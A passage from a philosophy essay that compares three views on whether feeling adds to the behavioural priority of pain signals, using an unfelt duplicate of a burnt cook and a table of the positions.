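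James's argument is therefore strong against views on which feelings have no effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show that feeling adds anything to a signal's priority. If being in pain simply is having a signal with the right kind of priority, then pain affects behaviour because the signal does, and the match between pain and harm needs no further explanation. James's argument is a bigger problem for the 2024 hypothesis. A feeling that correctly explained why an animal was running away would feel bad, but natural selection could favour correct explanations over wrong ones only if the difference affected what the animal did.

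### An unfelt duplicate

The three positions differ on whether the cook who grabbed a hot pan could have a duplicate who feels nothing but whose nervous system gives each signal the same priority as the cook's does. They also differ on what such a duplicate would do.

| Position | Could the duplicate exist? | What would the duplicate do? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling is the right kind of priority | No, because anyone with the cook's priorities would feel pain | The question doesn't arise |
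| Feeling adds something to priority | Possibly | Protect the hand less well than the cook |
| Feeling accompanies priority | Yes, at least in imagination | Exactly what the cook does, including saying that it hurts |

Solms and colleagues hold the first position. So would Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman if they said that incurring a vital cost simply is pain. People who hold this position have to say which kind of priority is the right kind, one that the cook has and the mower doesn't, and explain why the duplicate seems so easy to imagine.

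Dawkins's answer to his own question belongs with the second position, and it faces a dilemma. If the duplicate's warnings override its other goals exactly as often as the cook's do, the duplicate is not like the mutant who ignores red flags, and feeling adds nothing to the protection of the hand. If they override them less often, the duplicate doesn't have the cook's priorities. The best reply is probably that brains like ours can't give a signal that much power, with that much flexibility, unless it is felt. Other kinds of brain, or machines, might still manage it without feeling.

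The third position is consistent, but it has the strange consequence that the duplicate would hold the burnt hand under the tap, complain about the pain and ask a doctor for something to relieve it. If feelings have no effects, the cook's pain doesn't cause the cook's complaints either. The 2024 hypothesis avoids this because the half-zombie would behave differently from someone in pain. For the same reason, the hypothesis belongs with the second position, although its proponents deny that feelings cause behaviour.

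Behavior alone can't distinguish the first position from the third, since both allow the cook to do the same things. The second is easier to test. Suppose researchers found people who were awake and felt nothing when a noxious signal reached their brains, but who still lost their train of thought, guarded the hand for days and planned around it as the cook did. Feeling would then add little or nothing to what pain does. If unfelt signals never had this much influence, that would fit the second position, but a supporter of the first could say that those signals lacked the right kind of priority.
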